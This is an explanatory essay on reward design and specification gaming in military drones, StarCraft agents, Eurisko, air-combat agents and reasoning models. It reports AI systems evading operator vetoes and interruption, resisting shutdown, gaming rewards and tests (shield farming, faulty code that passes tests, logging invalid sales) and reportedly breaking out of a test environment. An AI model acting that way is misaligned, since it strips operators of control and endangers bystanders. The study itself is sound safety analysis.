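If an operator forces a drone home from a valley, Q-learning still estimates the valley's value from the best action available there. Sarsa uses the forced flight home instead, so it learns to avoid places where recalls happen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the forced one.

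The guarantee holds only in the long run, for an agent that keeps trying every action in every situation. To allow those trials, the system must sometimes ignore the button early in training, and obey it with a probability that rises towards 1. Ignoring the button is unacceptable with a live warhead, though harmless in a simulator. The proof also does not cover every kind of learning, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of miniature test environments, including one where the agent can disable its interruption by stepping on a square. It classes policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps.

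Safe interruptibility is even harder to achieve in groups of drones. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017) give conditions that are sufficient when the agents learn about their joint actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent learners can still be made safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

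The method also doesn't fix a bad score. If the simulator represents a veto as an event in the world that locks the weapon, Q-learning will find ways around the lock as readily as around any other obstacle. An agent that learns nothing from interruptions also can't learn from a veto whether it was right about a target, so after an operator vetoes a strike on an ambulance, it will propose the same strike again. In the Off-Switch Game, the veto is valuable because the agent treats it as evidence.

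### When no order arrives

Radio links often fail for reasons the weapon did not cause. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. The scores here are for a drone that loses its link at the start of the 20-target mission, before the operator has approved anything, and does not regain it.

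| Behaviour without a link | Score | What an enemy achieves by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes any target it finds | 200 | Removes the veto but does not stop the attack |
| Strikes only targets already approved | 0 | Blocks new approvals, and any recall |
| Holds fire until the link returns | 0 | Stops the attack while the jamming lasts |
| Flies home | 0 | Ends the mission |

If the drone holds fire when it loses contact, the enemy can protect a whole column of vehicles with a jammer, but letting it fire rewards it with 60 points for losing contact.

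A possible compromise is to let a drone that loses contact strike only targets the operator has already approved. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which a new version replaced in January 2023, required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The rule protects the veto better than the recall. If the operator approves 14 targets and the drone loses contact after striking five, it can strike the other nine even if the operator tries to recall it. Losing the link then earns the drone the same 90 points as ignoring the recall.

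### Orders that arrive too late

A drone can also escape a veto by striking before it arrives. Suppose the operator needs six seconds to study an image and decide, and the order takes another second to reach and stop the weapon. A drone that hits each target five seconds after reporting it will destroy all 20 without disobeying an order or tampering with the link. Its mission log would show only that six vetoes arrived late.

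The same delay limits a recall during the attack. A munition that dives from 1,000 metres at 100 metres a second hits the ground after ten seconds. An operator who notices a bystander four seconds into the dive and needs seven seconds to stop it is too late. A compulsory pause before each strike would restore the veto, but some targets would move away in the meantime. In the Off-Switch Game example, a 44 per cent chance of losing the target reduces the value of waiting from 9 points to 5, the same as striking at once.

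Manufacturers advertise the ability to call off an attack. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers present most of them as having a two-way link and a way to abort the strike. One is the Israeli Harop, whose manufacturer, IAI (2025), describes it as supervised by a human who can abort the mission. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) gives the range of its data link as about 200 kilometres. IAI also advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, which helps the munition find its way but does not show that an abort order will get through. For the smaller Mini Harpy, Janes quotes the company as promising control "up to the last moment". None of these descriptions gives the delay between an abort order and its effect, which determines how late an operator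 can still stop the strike.

### Learned avoidance and missing recall

According to Bode and Watts, the older Harpy, built to attack radars, can apply force without human intervention after activation, though it is unclear whether anyone has used it that way. A Harpy in that mode could hit a radar after its user had changed their mind, because its designers gave it no recall. No reward function shaped its behaviour, so it would not have learned to evade one. The harm to people near the radar would be the same as if a learned agent had evaded its recall, but the remedy differs. A weapon without a recall needs a receiver for recall commands or tighter limits on when anyone may launch it, while a learned agent that avoids its recall already has a receiver and needs a different score and new training.

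It can be hard to tell whether an agent is avoiding vetoes or losing contact with its operator for another reason. Flying low behind a ridge hides a drone from enemy radar and also cuts it off from its operator, so a drone that keeps losing contact there may only be avoiding radar. One way to find out is to train two copies, one with a simulated operator who vetoes strikes and one with an operator who approves everything. If only the first copy flies behind the ridge, it is probably avoiding vetoes, whereas radar is the likelier reason if both do.

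Learned avoidance remains a prospect in loitering munitions. Bode and Watts found references to AI of any kind for only two fielded models, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. A mention of AI in a brochure does not mean that reinforcement learning chose the weapon's route or its response to a recall.

### Whether the agent can affect its command link

One objection is that the incentive matters only if the agent can represent its command link and affect it. Soares and colleagues accept a version of this. They write that it is straightforward to program a simple agent to stop when a button is pressed, and that the problem begins when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who hold it. A missile guidance program whose only outputs are fin movements, and whose training never included an operator, has no such option.

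Thorstad makes a related objection to arguments that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that gives weight to human preferences has a reason to comply, and the theorems about resistance leave this out. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) and Thorstad report tests in 2025 and 2026 in which some AI models sometimes resisted shutdown, at rates that varied with the model, the task and the clarity of the order. Thorstad's argument is less reassuring about a drone trained on a count of kills, because that score gives no weight to its operator's preferences.

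The system does need to be able to affect the link, as the objection says, but it does not need general intelligence. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent disables the interruption by stepping onto a marked square, which it can learn to do by trial and error without any concept of a switch. A drone may be able to block a veto in a similar way by flying low. Training can favour low flight if the drone observes its position, can fly below the ridge line, and scores higher on runs where no veto gets through. Removing the operator and the radio mast from the simulator's list of targets would not prevent this if the simulator models how hills block radio signals.

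## Battle simulations in which agents scored without winning

The drone in the veto examples is imaginary, but researchers have watched real learned agents find unintended ways to score in battle games. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a widely used test bed based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each of its 22 scenarios is a fight between two armies. A separate learned agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what lies within a fixed distance of that unit. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written program, controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the learned agents. The measure of success is the win rate, the share of battles the learned agents win.

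SMAC can reward the agents only for the outcome of the battle, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default it uses a shaped reward. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which presents a free reimplementation of the benchmark, gives the default formula. At each step the whole team receives one point for each point of enemy health or shield it removes, plus 10 for each enemy unit it kills and 200 for winning the battle. The formula does not count the team's own losses. The program scales the total so that a straightforward win comes to 20.

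### Enemies left alive to be shot again

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's alien races, have shields that regenerate when the unit hasn't been hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a unit's shields recover and shooting them away again when they could have killed it.

The benchmark's own numbers show why this pays. In one scenario the agents face three Zealots, a Protoss unit to which *QMIX* (2018), a paper on a training method later tested on SMAC, assigns 100 points of health and 50 of shield. A straightforward win earns

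3 × (100 + 50) + 3 × 10 + 200 = 680 points before scaling.

Suppose a Zealot has no shields and one point of health left. Killing it earns the agents 11 points. If they instead wait for its shields to recover, which takes only time, they earn 50 points for shooting the shields down again and can still collect the 11 afterwards. Each refill is therefore worth more than four times as much as the kill.

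The last Zealot is different, because killing it also wins the battle and so earns 211 points. Agents that never kill it need five shield refills to score more than that. Against a Stalker, which has 80 points of shield, they need three. They can score even more by shooting away shields until just before the time limit and then killing the last enemy. Raising the winning bonus to 2,000 would not prevent this. It would give agents a much stronger reason to win, but no added reason to win early.

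Discounting changes this, because a delayed bonus is worth less. If a refill takes k steps, and the time needed to shoot the shields away is ignored, waiting for one more refill pays when

(211 + 50) · γᵏ > 211.

With γ at 0.99, that holds for refills of up to 21 steps, about ten seconds of game time in SMAClite. A winning bonus of 2,000 would cut the limit to two steps. But while several Zealots are alive, the agents can shoot at one as another recovers, so they hardly have to wait.

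These bonuses are from the published benchmark. Samvelyan's account does not give the ones used when the agents found the exploit. Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched the exploit but do not describe how. Some of the loophole evidently remained, since Michalski and colleagues warn that totals can exceed 20 when health and shields regenerate. Even so, in Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, agents trained with QMIX won every battle against three Zealots in the median training run. They may also have collected extra shield points, which a win rate would not show.

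An obvious fix is to deduct points whenever shields recover, so that a full cycle earns nothing. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022) describes a reward with this property for TigerClaw, a StarCraft II scenario in which a Blue Force must cross a dry riverbed and fight a Red Force. The reward adds 10 points for crossing and subtracts 10 for retreating, so going back and forth gains nothing. It also adds 10 for destroying a Red unit and subtracts 10 for losing a Blue one. This penalizes friendly losses, but it also makes destroying one Red unit worth as much as the crossing.

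Agents can also deal damage without winning because they never learn the winning strategy. SMAC's "corridor" scenario pits six friendly Zealots against 24 Zerglings, small, fast creatures that win by surrounding their opponents. To win, the Zealots have to move to a narrow passage before they fight. In most training runs they never learned to do this, and only damaged whatever was in reach. QMIX had a median win rate of zero there, although its best run won 75 per cent of its battles. Winning would have earned these agents a higher score, so they failed to maximise their score as well as to win. Better exploration would help them, but in the shield case it would make the exploit easier to find.

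### Agents that let another program fight

Agents can also exploit a reward given only for victory. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's developers, told Dharna and colleagues about a case in which the team dropped the shaped reward and rewarded only wins. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control of the team and fought the battle for them.

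The reward here was for winning, and the team was winning more, so the reward was not a poor proxy. The fault lay in the boundary between the training software and the game, which the developers changed so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the shield patch, but Foerster says it came in the first experiments, so it is unclear whether fixing one exploit led to the other.

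The win rate would have exposed a team that shot at shields until time ran out, but this team won its battles, so somebody had to watch them to find the problem. Samvelyan and colleagues also closed a similar gap in the published benchmark. Idle units in StarCraft II normally fire back when attacked, without an order, and the researchers disabled this for the learned side so that the agents would have to find their own tactics.

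A drone could have the same kind of boundary if a conventional autopilot takes over whenever its learned controller leaves a set area. Testers who recorded only completed missions would credit the learned controller with the autopilot's skill. They would discover the error when the drone had to operate somewhere the autopilot could not handle.

### Eurisko's fleets

Decades before SMAC, Douglas Lenat, then an assistant professor at Stanford University, created Eurisko, a program that won two wargame tournaments with fleets no human player would have built. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, is the fullest early account. In the game, a version of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player had an imaginary trillion credits to design a fleet. Lenat supplied 146 concepts, such as acceleration and damage, and rules of thumb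 for combining them. Eurisko then designed fleets, fought them against each other in about 10,000 simulated battles, and revised its rules according to the results.

Most contestants at the 1981 championship brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. In its first battle, it lost 50 ships in four rounds of fire but destroyed 19 of the enemy's 20, and won with 46 left. It also had a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit and could survive after every other ship had been destroyed.

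Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, because he checked the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. Retellings often credit the program alone. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet* reproduces a version of the story from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, in which Lenat says that nobody connected with the program had seen the game played before the tournament. He was less definite with Johnson, telling him "I don't think I even watched anybody play it."

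The 1981 fleet is well documented. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing collins355 posted on a game publisher's forum, also has 96 ships, 75 of them of one armoured class. At the listed price of about 13 billion credits each, those 75 would take up 977 billion of the trillion-credit budget. The second victory is harder to check. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand. He said Eurisko won again because its rules of thumb were general enough to carry over, and that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it entered and won in 1983. He did not enter. Pete, a Traveller player trying to reconstruct the events 35 years later, found that accounts disagreed on whether special tournament rules applied, and was still looking for the make-up of the 1982 fleet.

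It is a stretch to call this specification gaming, since the objective was to win under the rules and Eurisko did. It exploited the rulebook's model of war, in which armour was cheap protection against many guns and a ship's loss mattered only if it decided the battle. According to collins355, each ship of the main class had a crew of 131. The 50 ships lost in the first battle could have carried more than 6,000 people, and the tournament did not penalise their deaths. A navy that bought such a fleet because it won in the game would be relying on the game's designers to have got both armour and casualties right.

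Johnson also describes a clearer case of gaming inside the program. Eurisko gave each concept and rule of thumb a "Worth" of up to 1,000, and recorded which rule had created it. During one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly discovered rule kept rising. The rule looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

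Reasoning models are language models that developers train, partly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested such models on eight tasks in which an unintended action would score well. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, a programmer must pass a set of tests, but one test requires a wrong answer, so only deliberately faulty code passes them all. In a third, the model must summarise an article, but the file is empty and the grader checks little more than the format of the answer.

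Every leading model tested gamed most of the eight tasks at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. The sales task closely resembles a squadron reporting doubtful strikes as confirmed, except that in the sales task the software both does the work and fills in the report.

To find out whether training was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent, so a model that had gamed 10 runs in 100 would then game between 13 and 27. The average rise was 43 per cent on tasks without coding and 301 per cent on coding tasks, which resemble much of the models' training material. In the pair with the smallest rise, the earlier model had already learned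 from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, so that comparison probably understates the effect.

All six models in that comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. By contrast, telling the models not to use the particular exploit brought the gaming rate close to zero in the sales task, but had less effect in the task with faulty programming tests. In the task with the empty file, permission to skip it cut gaming to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7 per cent. As with a penalty for attacking the operator, whoever writes such an instruction must already know about the exploit.

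Most of these models date from 2025, and the researchers deliberately built an opportunity to cheat into the tasks, so the percentages do not measure how often current models game ordinary work. There is also evidence of gaming outside such tests. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems, reportedly to cheat on the test.

### From a game to a weapon

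A game can show, cheaply and safely, that a particular reward produces a particular behaviour in a particular environment, but not how often a weapon would behave that way. SMAC also excludes some dangers by design. Its attack command accepts only enemy units as targets, so an agent cannot learn to fire on its own side, as the drone in Tucker Hamilton's story did. There are no civilians, nobody surrenders, and no operator can veto an attack. An agent receives the side and the exact health and shields of each unit within its range of vision, while a real drone has to guess from an image whether a launcher is working, wrecked or a dummy.

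Even a high win rate is weaker evidence of fighting skill than it seems. Researchers later found that a policy that observes only the elapsed time does well in many SMAC scenarios. Such a policy has in effect memorised a sequence of moves, which would be of little use against an enemy who starts somewhere else.

Whether an exploit works outside the simulator depends on what it exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from launching fireballs, sometimes for an entire run. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that this kind of policy fails in the actual game. A weapon with such a flaw would mainly endanger the troops relying on it, and field trials would probably reveal the problem. Learned behavior transfers more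 easily when both environments follow the same rules. Michalski and colleagues moved agents from SMAClite into the original StarCraft II benchmark without further training and found that their earlier training improved their scores there.

Shield farming could carry over too, because crews repair damaged radars. A more realistic simulator, like those used to train dogfighting agents, would remove many glitches like those in Doom. But it would also model the repair crews more accurately, which would give an agent rewarded for damage a reason to leave them alive and working.

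## Air combat agents from the AlphaDogfight Trials to flight tests

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest between AI agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, held the trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether an agent could learn to fight another aircraft at close range. They were a precursor to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which later put such agents in control of a real jet. The simulator modelled real flight in detail, and Lockheed Martin's team published its reward function term by term, so readers can trace how particular terms affected the way an agent fought.

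### How the simulator scored a fight

DARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build the simulator and run the events. Eight teams took part, including Lockheed Martin, several small companies and a university research institute (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). In November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents that APL had written, and in May 2020 the agents fought one another. The finals, which APL broadcast online over three days in August 2020, ended with a match between the winning agent and a human pilot.

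Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), who built Lockheed Martin's agent, set out the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without any sensor error. Nobody fired a gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line along which its nose pointed. At a distance of d feet, the opponent lost health at a rate of

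(3000 − d)/2500 per second.

The damage rate is 2,000/2,500 = 0.8 per second at 1,000 feet and 500/2,500 = 0.2 per second at 2,500 feet. If full health is 1, an attacker has to hold its aim for 1.25 seconds at 1,000 feet, or five seconds at 2,500 feet, to destroy its target. The rate drops to zero at distances under 500 feet.

This formula makes a head-on pass very valuable. Suppose two jets approach each other at a combined 1,250 feet per second, about 850 miles per hour. They go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in two seconds, while the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 per second, averaging 0.5. An agent that keeps its nose on the other aircraft throughout does 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of damage, enough to destroy an undamaged opponent. The opponent can do the same, so the agent that aims better wins the pass.

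An aircraft lost immediately if it flew below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### The terms of Lockheed Martin's reward

The simulator rewarded agents for the damage they dealt. An untrained agent rarely gets its nose within one degree of another jet, so Pope and colleagues used reward shaping, which also rewarded their agent for intermediate steps. They trained three separate policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The control-zone policy tried to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent could not shake it off. The two shooter policies, one aggressive and one conservative, focused on getting the opponent into the cone.

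| Term | Effect on the score | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Gain for pointing at the opponent from behind, loss for being in front of its nose | Control zone |
| Closure | Gain for closing in from behind, loss for letting the opponent do so | Control zone |
| Too close | Loss for crowding the opponent and risking an overshoot | Control zone |
| Track angle | Loss that grows as the nose points further from the opponent | Shooters, selector |
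| Own aim | Gain for having the opponent in the cone at a suitable range | All |
| Opponent's aim | Loss for being in the opponent's cone | All |
| Hard deck | Loss for flying too low | All |

Former military pilots and officers watched recordings of the policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until the flying looked right. The selector's reward stayed closer to the simulator's damage score, with large terms for aim and a small one for track angle.

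The small term that nudged the agent to point at its opponent seems to have turned draws into wins. The team tested each version of the agent in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The version it entered in the finals won 191 and lost 57. A later version, whose selector had only the two aim terms, won 150 and lost 59. The rest were draws. The comparison is imperfect because the control-zone policy in the later version had trained for an extra week.

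### Why the shooters attacked head on

The track angle is the angle between an agent's nose and its opponent. The adverse angle, as Pope and colleagues call it, measures the agent's position relative to the opponent's tail, from 0 degrees directly behind the opponent to 180 degrees in front of its nose. The relative-position term uses both angles. When the agent is pointing straight at its opponent, the term is +1 from directly behind, 0 from the side and −1 from head on. The control-zone policy therefore learns to get behind its opponent.

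For the shooters, the team replaced that term with one that depends only on the track angle θ:

r = −(θ/180)^(4/9).

This formula gives 0, its highest value, whenever the aircraft's nose points exactly at the opponent, whether from behind, the side or head on. The exponent increases the penalty for small errors, so an aim that is 1.8 degrees off loses 0.13 points instead of the 0.01 it would lose if the penalty were proportional to the error. The shooters therefore had a strong incentive to aim precisely but none to get behind the opponent first. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on.

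The team did not treat this as a fault, because the selector could switch to the control-zone policy when position mattered more. In the seventh version of the agent, the selector's reward also used the track angle instead of the adverse angle. The margin of wins over losses rose from 95 to 111, but this version also had a third policy to choose from, which may explain the improvement.

### Penalties for flying low

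A reward for damage does not account for altitude, and agents in trouble often dived. Heron Systems, a small company, won the trials. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week (*DARPA*) that in earlier rounds his agents had hit the hard deck "almost 50% of the time in defensive situations". Before the finals, his team focused on reducing that number to zero.

Lockheed Martin's altitude penalty begins well above the deck, so an agent loses points while it still has room to pull up. The penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points per step at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200. Each low-level policy had already learned to stay high. Pope and colleagues gave the selector the same penalty anyway, because switching rapidly between policies that were safe on their own could still take the aircraft too low.

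The penalty may also have closed a loophole. An agent with an opponent on its tail loses points at every step, and crashing ends both the fight and the losses. Unless the penalty for crashing is large enough, a crash can be the highest-scoring way out of a bad position. It is unclear from Bell's account whether his agents had learned to do this or were simply flying badly under pressure.

### More shots, less damage

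Lockheed Martin's agent reached the final and lost to Heron's by 16 fights to 4. Pope and colleagues found that it had scored 7 per cent more shots than its opponent, but from farther away, so the average shot did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. In most fights Lockheed Martin's agent did not survive the first exchange, and Heron's agent finished with little health left.

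The team concluded that it had inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories, and it suspects that a decision made to speed up training was a cause. Fights normally ended so soon after the first hit that the shooter had little chance to learn from them, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. A single pass could then no longer destroy an aircraft, and a good position for the next pass was worth more than a few extra hits. The agent also had no information about its opponent's health and no reward tied to it.

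The published reward points to another likely cause. The simulator does more damage the closer the attacker gets, down to 500 feet, but Lockheed Martin's reward for aim fades out below 1,000 feet. At 800 feet, a shot does damage at 0.88 per second, close to the maximum, yet earns about 2 per cent of the full reward. The penalty for being in the opponent's cone stays at full strength there. In a head-on duel, the conservative shooter gains 3 points and loses 3 at every step at 1,500 feet, but at 800 feet it gains 0.05 and still loses 3. This reward favoured breaking off, which hurt the agent badly in the final. The last 300 feet of a full head-on pass account for 23 per cent of the damage.

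In this failure, the agent lost while following a score that differed from the contest's. It gained nothing by exploiting the contest, which distinguishes this case from the shield farming in StarCraft.

DeMay and colleagues warn that using expert knowledge to shape rewards is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended", and that it limits how good an agent can become, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. For their most advanced agents, they preferred a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and gradually approaches the real one. The agents trained against earlier copies of themselves and moved on when they won often enough. A curriculum can remove the need for intermediate rewards, but it still ends with the final game, so it does not fix flaws in that game's rules.

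*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, gives similar advice, observing that every added shaping term gives a policy something else to exploit. Revising the terms may not produce a competent agent either. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, describes trying to teach an agent to fly a simulated F-16 down a tunnel. The reward at first penalised distance from the centre. The next version gave points for passing markers, however far off-centre the aircraft was, and the last increased the points from 100 at the first marker to 38,000 at the final one. The agent still did not reach the end reliably, although a simple conventional autopilot did.

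### Heron's 5–0 win over a human pilot

Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign "Banger". Falco won all five fights, usually by turning hard at the start and shooting head-on as the aircraft met. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot. Banger changed tactics in the fifth fight and survived the early passes, but still lost. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0.

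Bell credits smooth control for the accurate aim of his agent, Falco. Falco issued about ten commands a second, while many competitors issued 50. In head-on passes, it did damage when the other aircraft's nose drifted out of line for a fraction of a second. It had trained for about five weeks, over billions of simulated dogfights, against a league of 102 agents.

Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces that make a pilot's task harder in a real turn. But the contest also dropped safety rules that shape pilots' habits. In training flights, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out shooting from nearly head on. Aviation Week reports that the simulator had no such safety bubble. Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft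 routinely broke these limits. Banger said that years of obeying them had made such attacks uncomfortable, and that the AI could exploit this.

### Gaming the simulator, or a sound tactic

The Next Web quotes Javorsek as saying that the agents could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered. He also remarked that simulation is "doomed to succeed".

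Several features of the simulator support this reading. The damage cone acts instantly and never runs out, whereas a real gun has limited ammunition and its bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target. The Navy commander calls a gun shot from the front a low-probability shot, with about three seconds to track the target, fire and avoid a collision. Falco had exact data to track with. A collision was also less of a danger to it, because Pope and colleagues list only two ways for an aircraft to lose: damage from the cone and sinking below the hard deck.

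The results also depended on the computer hardware. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. Over a fight with 50 decisions a second, those differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by rounding the numbers. The finding shows that a tiny numerical difference could decide a close fight, but it isn't evidence that Falco exploited an artefact.

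There is also a good case that the tactic is sound. The 500-foot bubble and the limit on angles exist to keep pilots alive in training, and an enemy would not observe them. The Navy commander writes that the aim when two fighters meet is always to shoot first. Banger would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy. On this view, the agent discovered a tactic that was surprising because pilots had trained themselves not to use it.

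The second reading is right about the tactic, since attacking head on doesn't defeat the purpose of a dogfight, but the simulator made the attack easier than it would be in the air and left out much of the risk. The first reading is probably right about the score, which counted a victory with almost no health left as a full victory, much as the Traveller tournament's scoring left out the crews that Eurisko lost. Accepting heavy damage to destroy an enemy fighter might be worthwhile for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but it would not be with a pilot aboard.

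The missing safety bubble is also hard to classify as a fault in the reward or in the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that the two together specify a task, so the boundary between these faults is fuzzy. APL could have made near misses fatal in the simulator, or the teams could have deducted points for them, and either change would have discouraged the same attacks. Running the 2020 agents again with realistic bullets, imperfect sensors and fatal collisions would show how much of the 5–0 result depended on the simulator.

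### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022.

The move to a real aircraft exposed another omission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The agents faced no penalty for structural damage, just as they had faced none for collisions in the 2020 trials, so some of the simulated victories may have relied on turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The team added structural limits before live flight.

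According to the official account, Kohler's (2024) *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. (Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that 21 flights took place before the dogfights began.) The dogfights followed in September 2023, with an agent flying the X-62A against human-piloted F-16s. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

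Breaking off at that distance would have made the head-on tactic much less effective in the 2020 simulator. In the pass described earlier, an agent that continued to 500 feet would have done 1 unit of damage and could have ended the fight in two seconds, while one that broke off at 2,000 feet would have done 0.16 units.

The aircraft also had protection that did not depend on what the agents had learned. A system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approached a limit, a trip disconnected the experimental controller, steadied the aircraft and gave control to a human safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and the AI team left it unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the system allowed the school to fly "completely unproven robots" with no more risk per test than an ordinary F-16 flight.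 *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports later tests, on the same aircraft, of a filter that adjusts commands before they breach a limit.

The other safeguard was the safety pilots, who could switch the agent off themselves. Kohler says they never had to during the dogfights.

### What officials withheld

The Air Force and DARPA did not say who won. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the win-loss ratio on national security grounds. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the programme at DARPA, told reporters that the outcome was classified and argued that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. That is reasonable if the question is whether an agent can fly safely near another aircraft, but without the results, outsiders cannot judge whether the tactics that won in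 simulation also worked in the air.

The official accounts also omit the agents' reward functions, the rule for deciding when one aircraft had hit the other, and the number of times an automatic safety trip took over. Kohler's statement about the safety switch covers only the pilots' own interventions. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft whose flight controls use machine learning.

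A more basic limit of the flight tests, according to Search, is that the agent on the X-62A did not have to find its opponent with sensors, because the other aircraft sent it the necessary data. Fewer than 100 numbers can describe an opponent's position and motion, while real sensors can deliver megabits every second, including false alarms and gaps. The flights also had no jamming and no uncooperative adversary. The agents had therefore moved from a simulated aircraft to a real one but still had much of the perfect information available to them in 2020.

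### Missiles, infrared sensors and standard F-16s

*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a later X-62A flight, in May 2024, that carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, while an agent flew the aircraft in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on Have Remy, a project in which agents learned to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the agents trained in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. This variation makes an agent less likely to rely on the quirks of any one simulation. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the final flights, late in the year, used a real jet and a simulated missile.

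*Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, claims robust transfer from simulator to aircraft over more than 100 test points. It also reports that engineers could reproduce in simulation what an agent had done in flight, correct it and send an update to the aircraft within hours. That should help them find behaviour that depends on a flaw in the simulator, provided the flaw shows up in flight. But flights with simulated missiles cannot reveal errors in the missile model.

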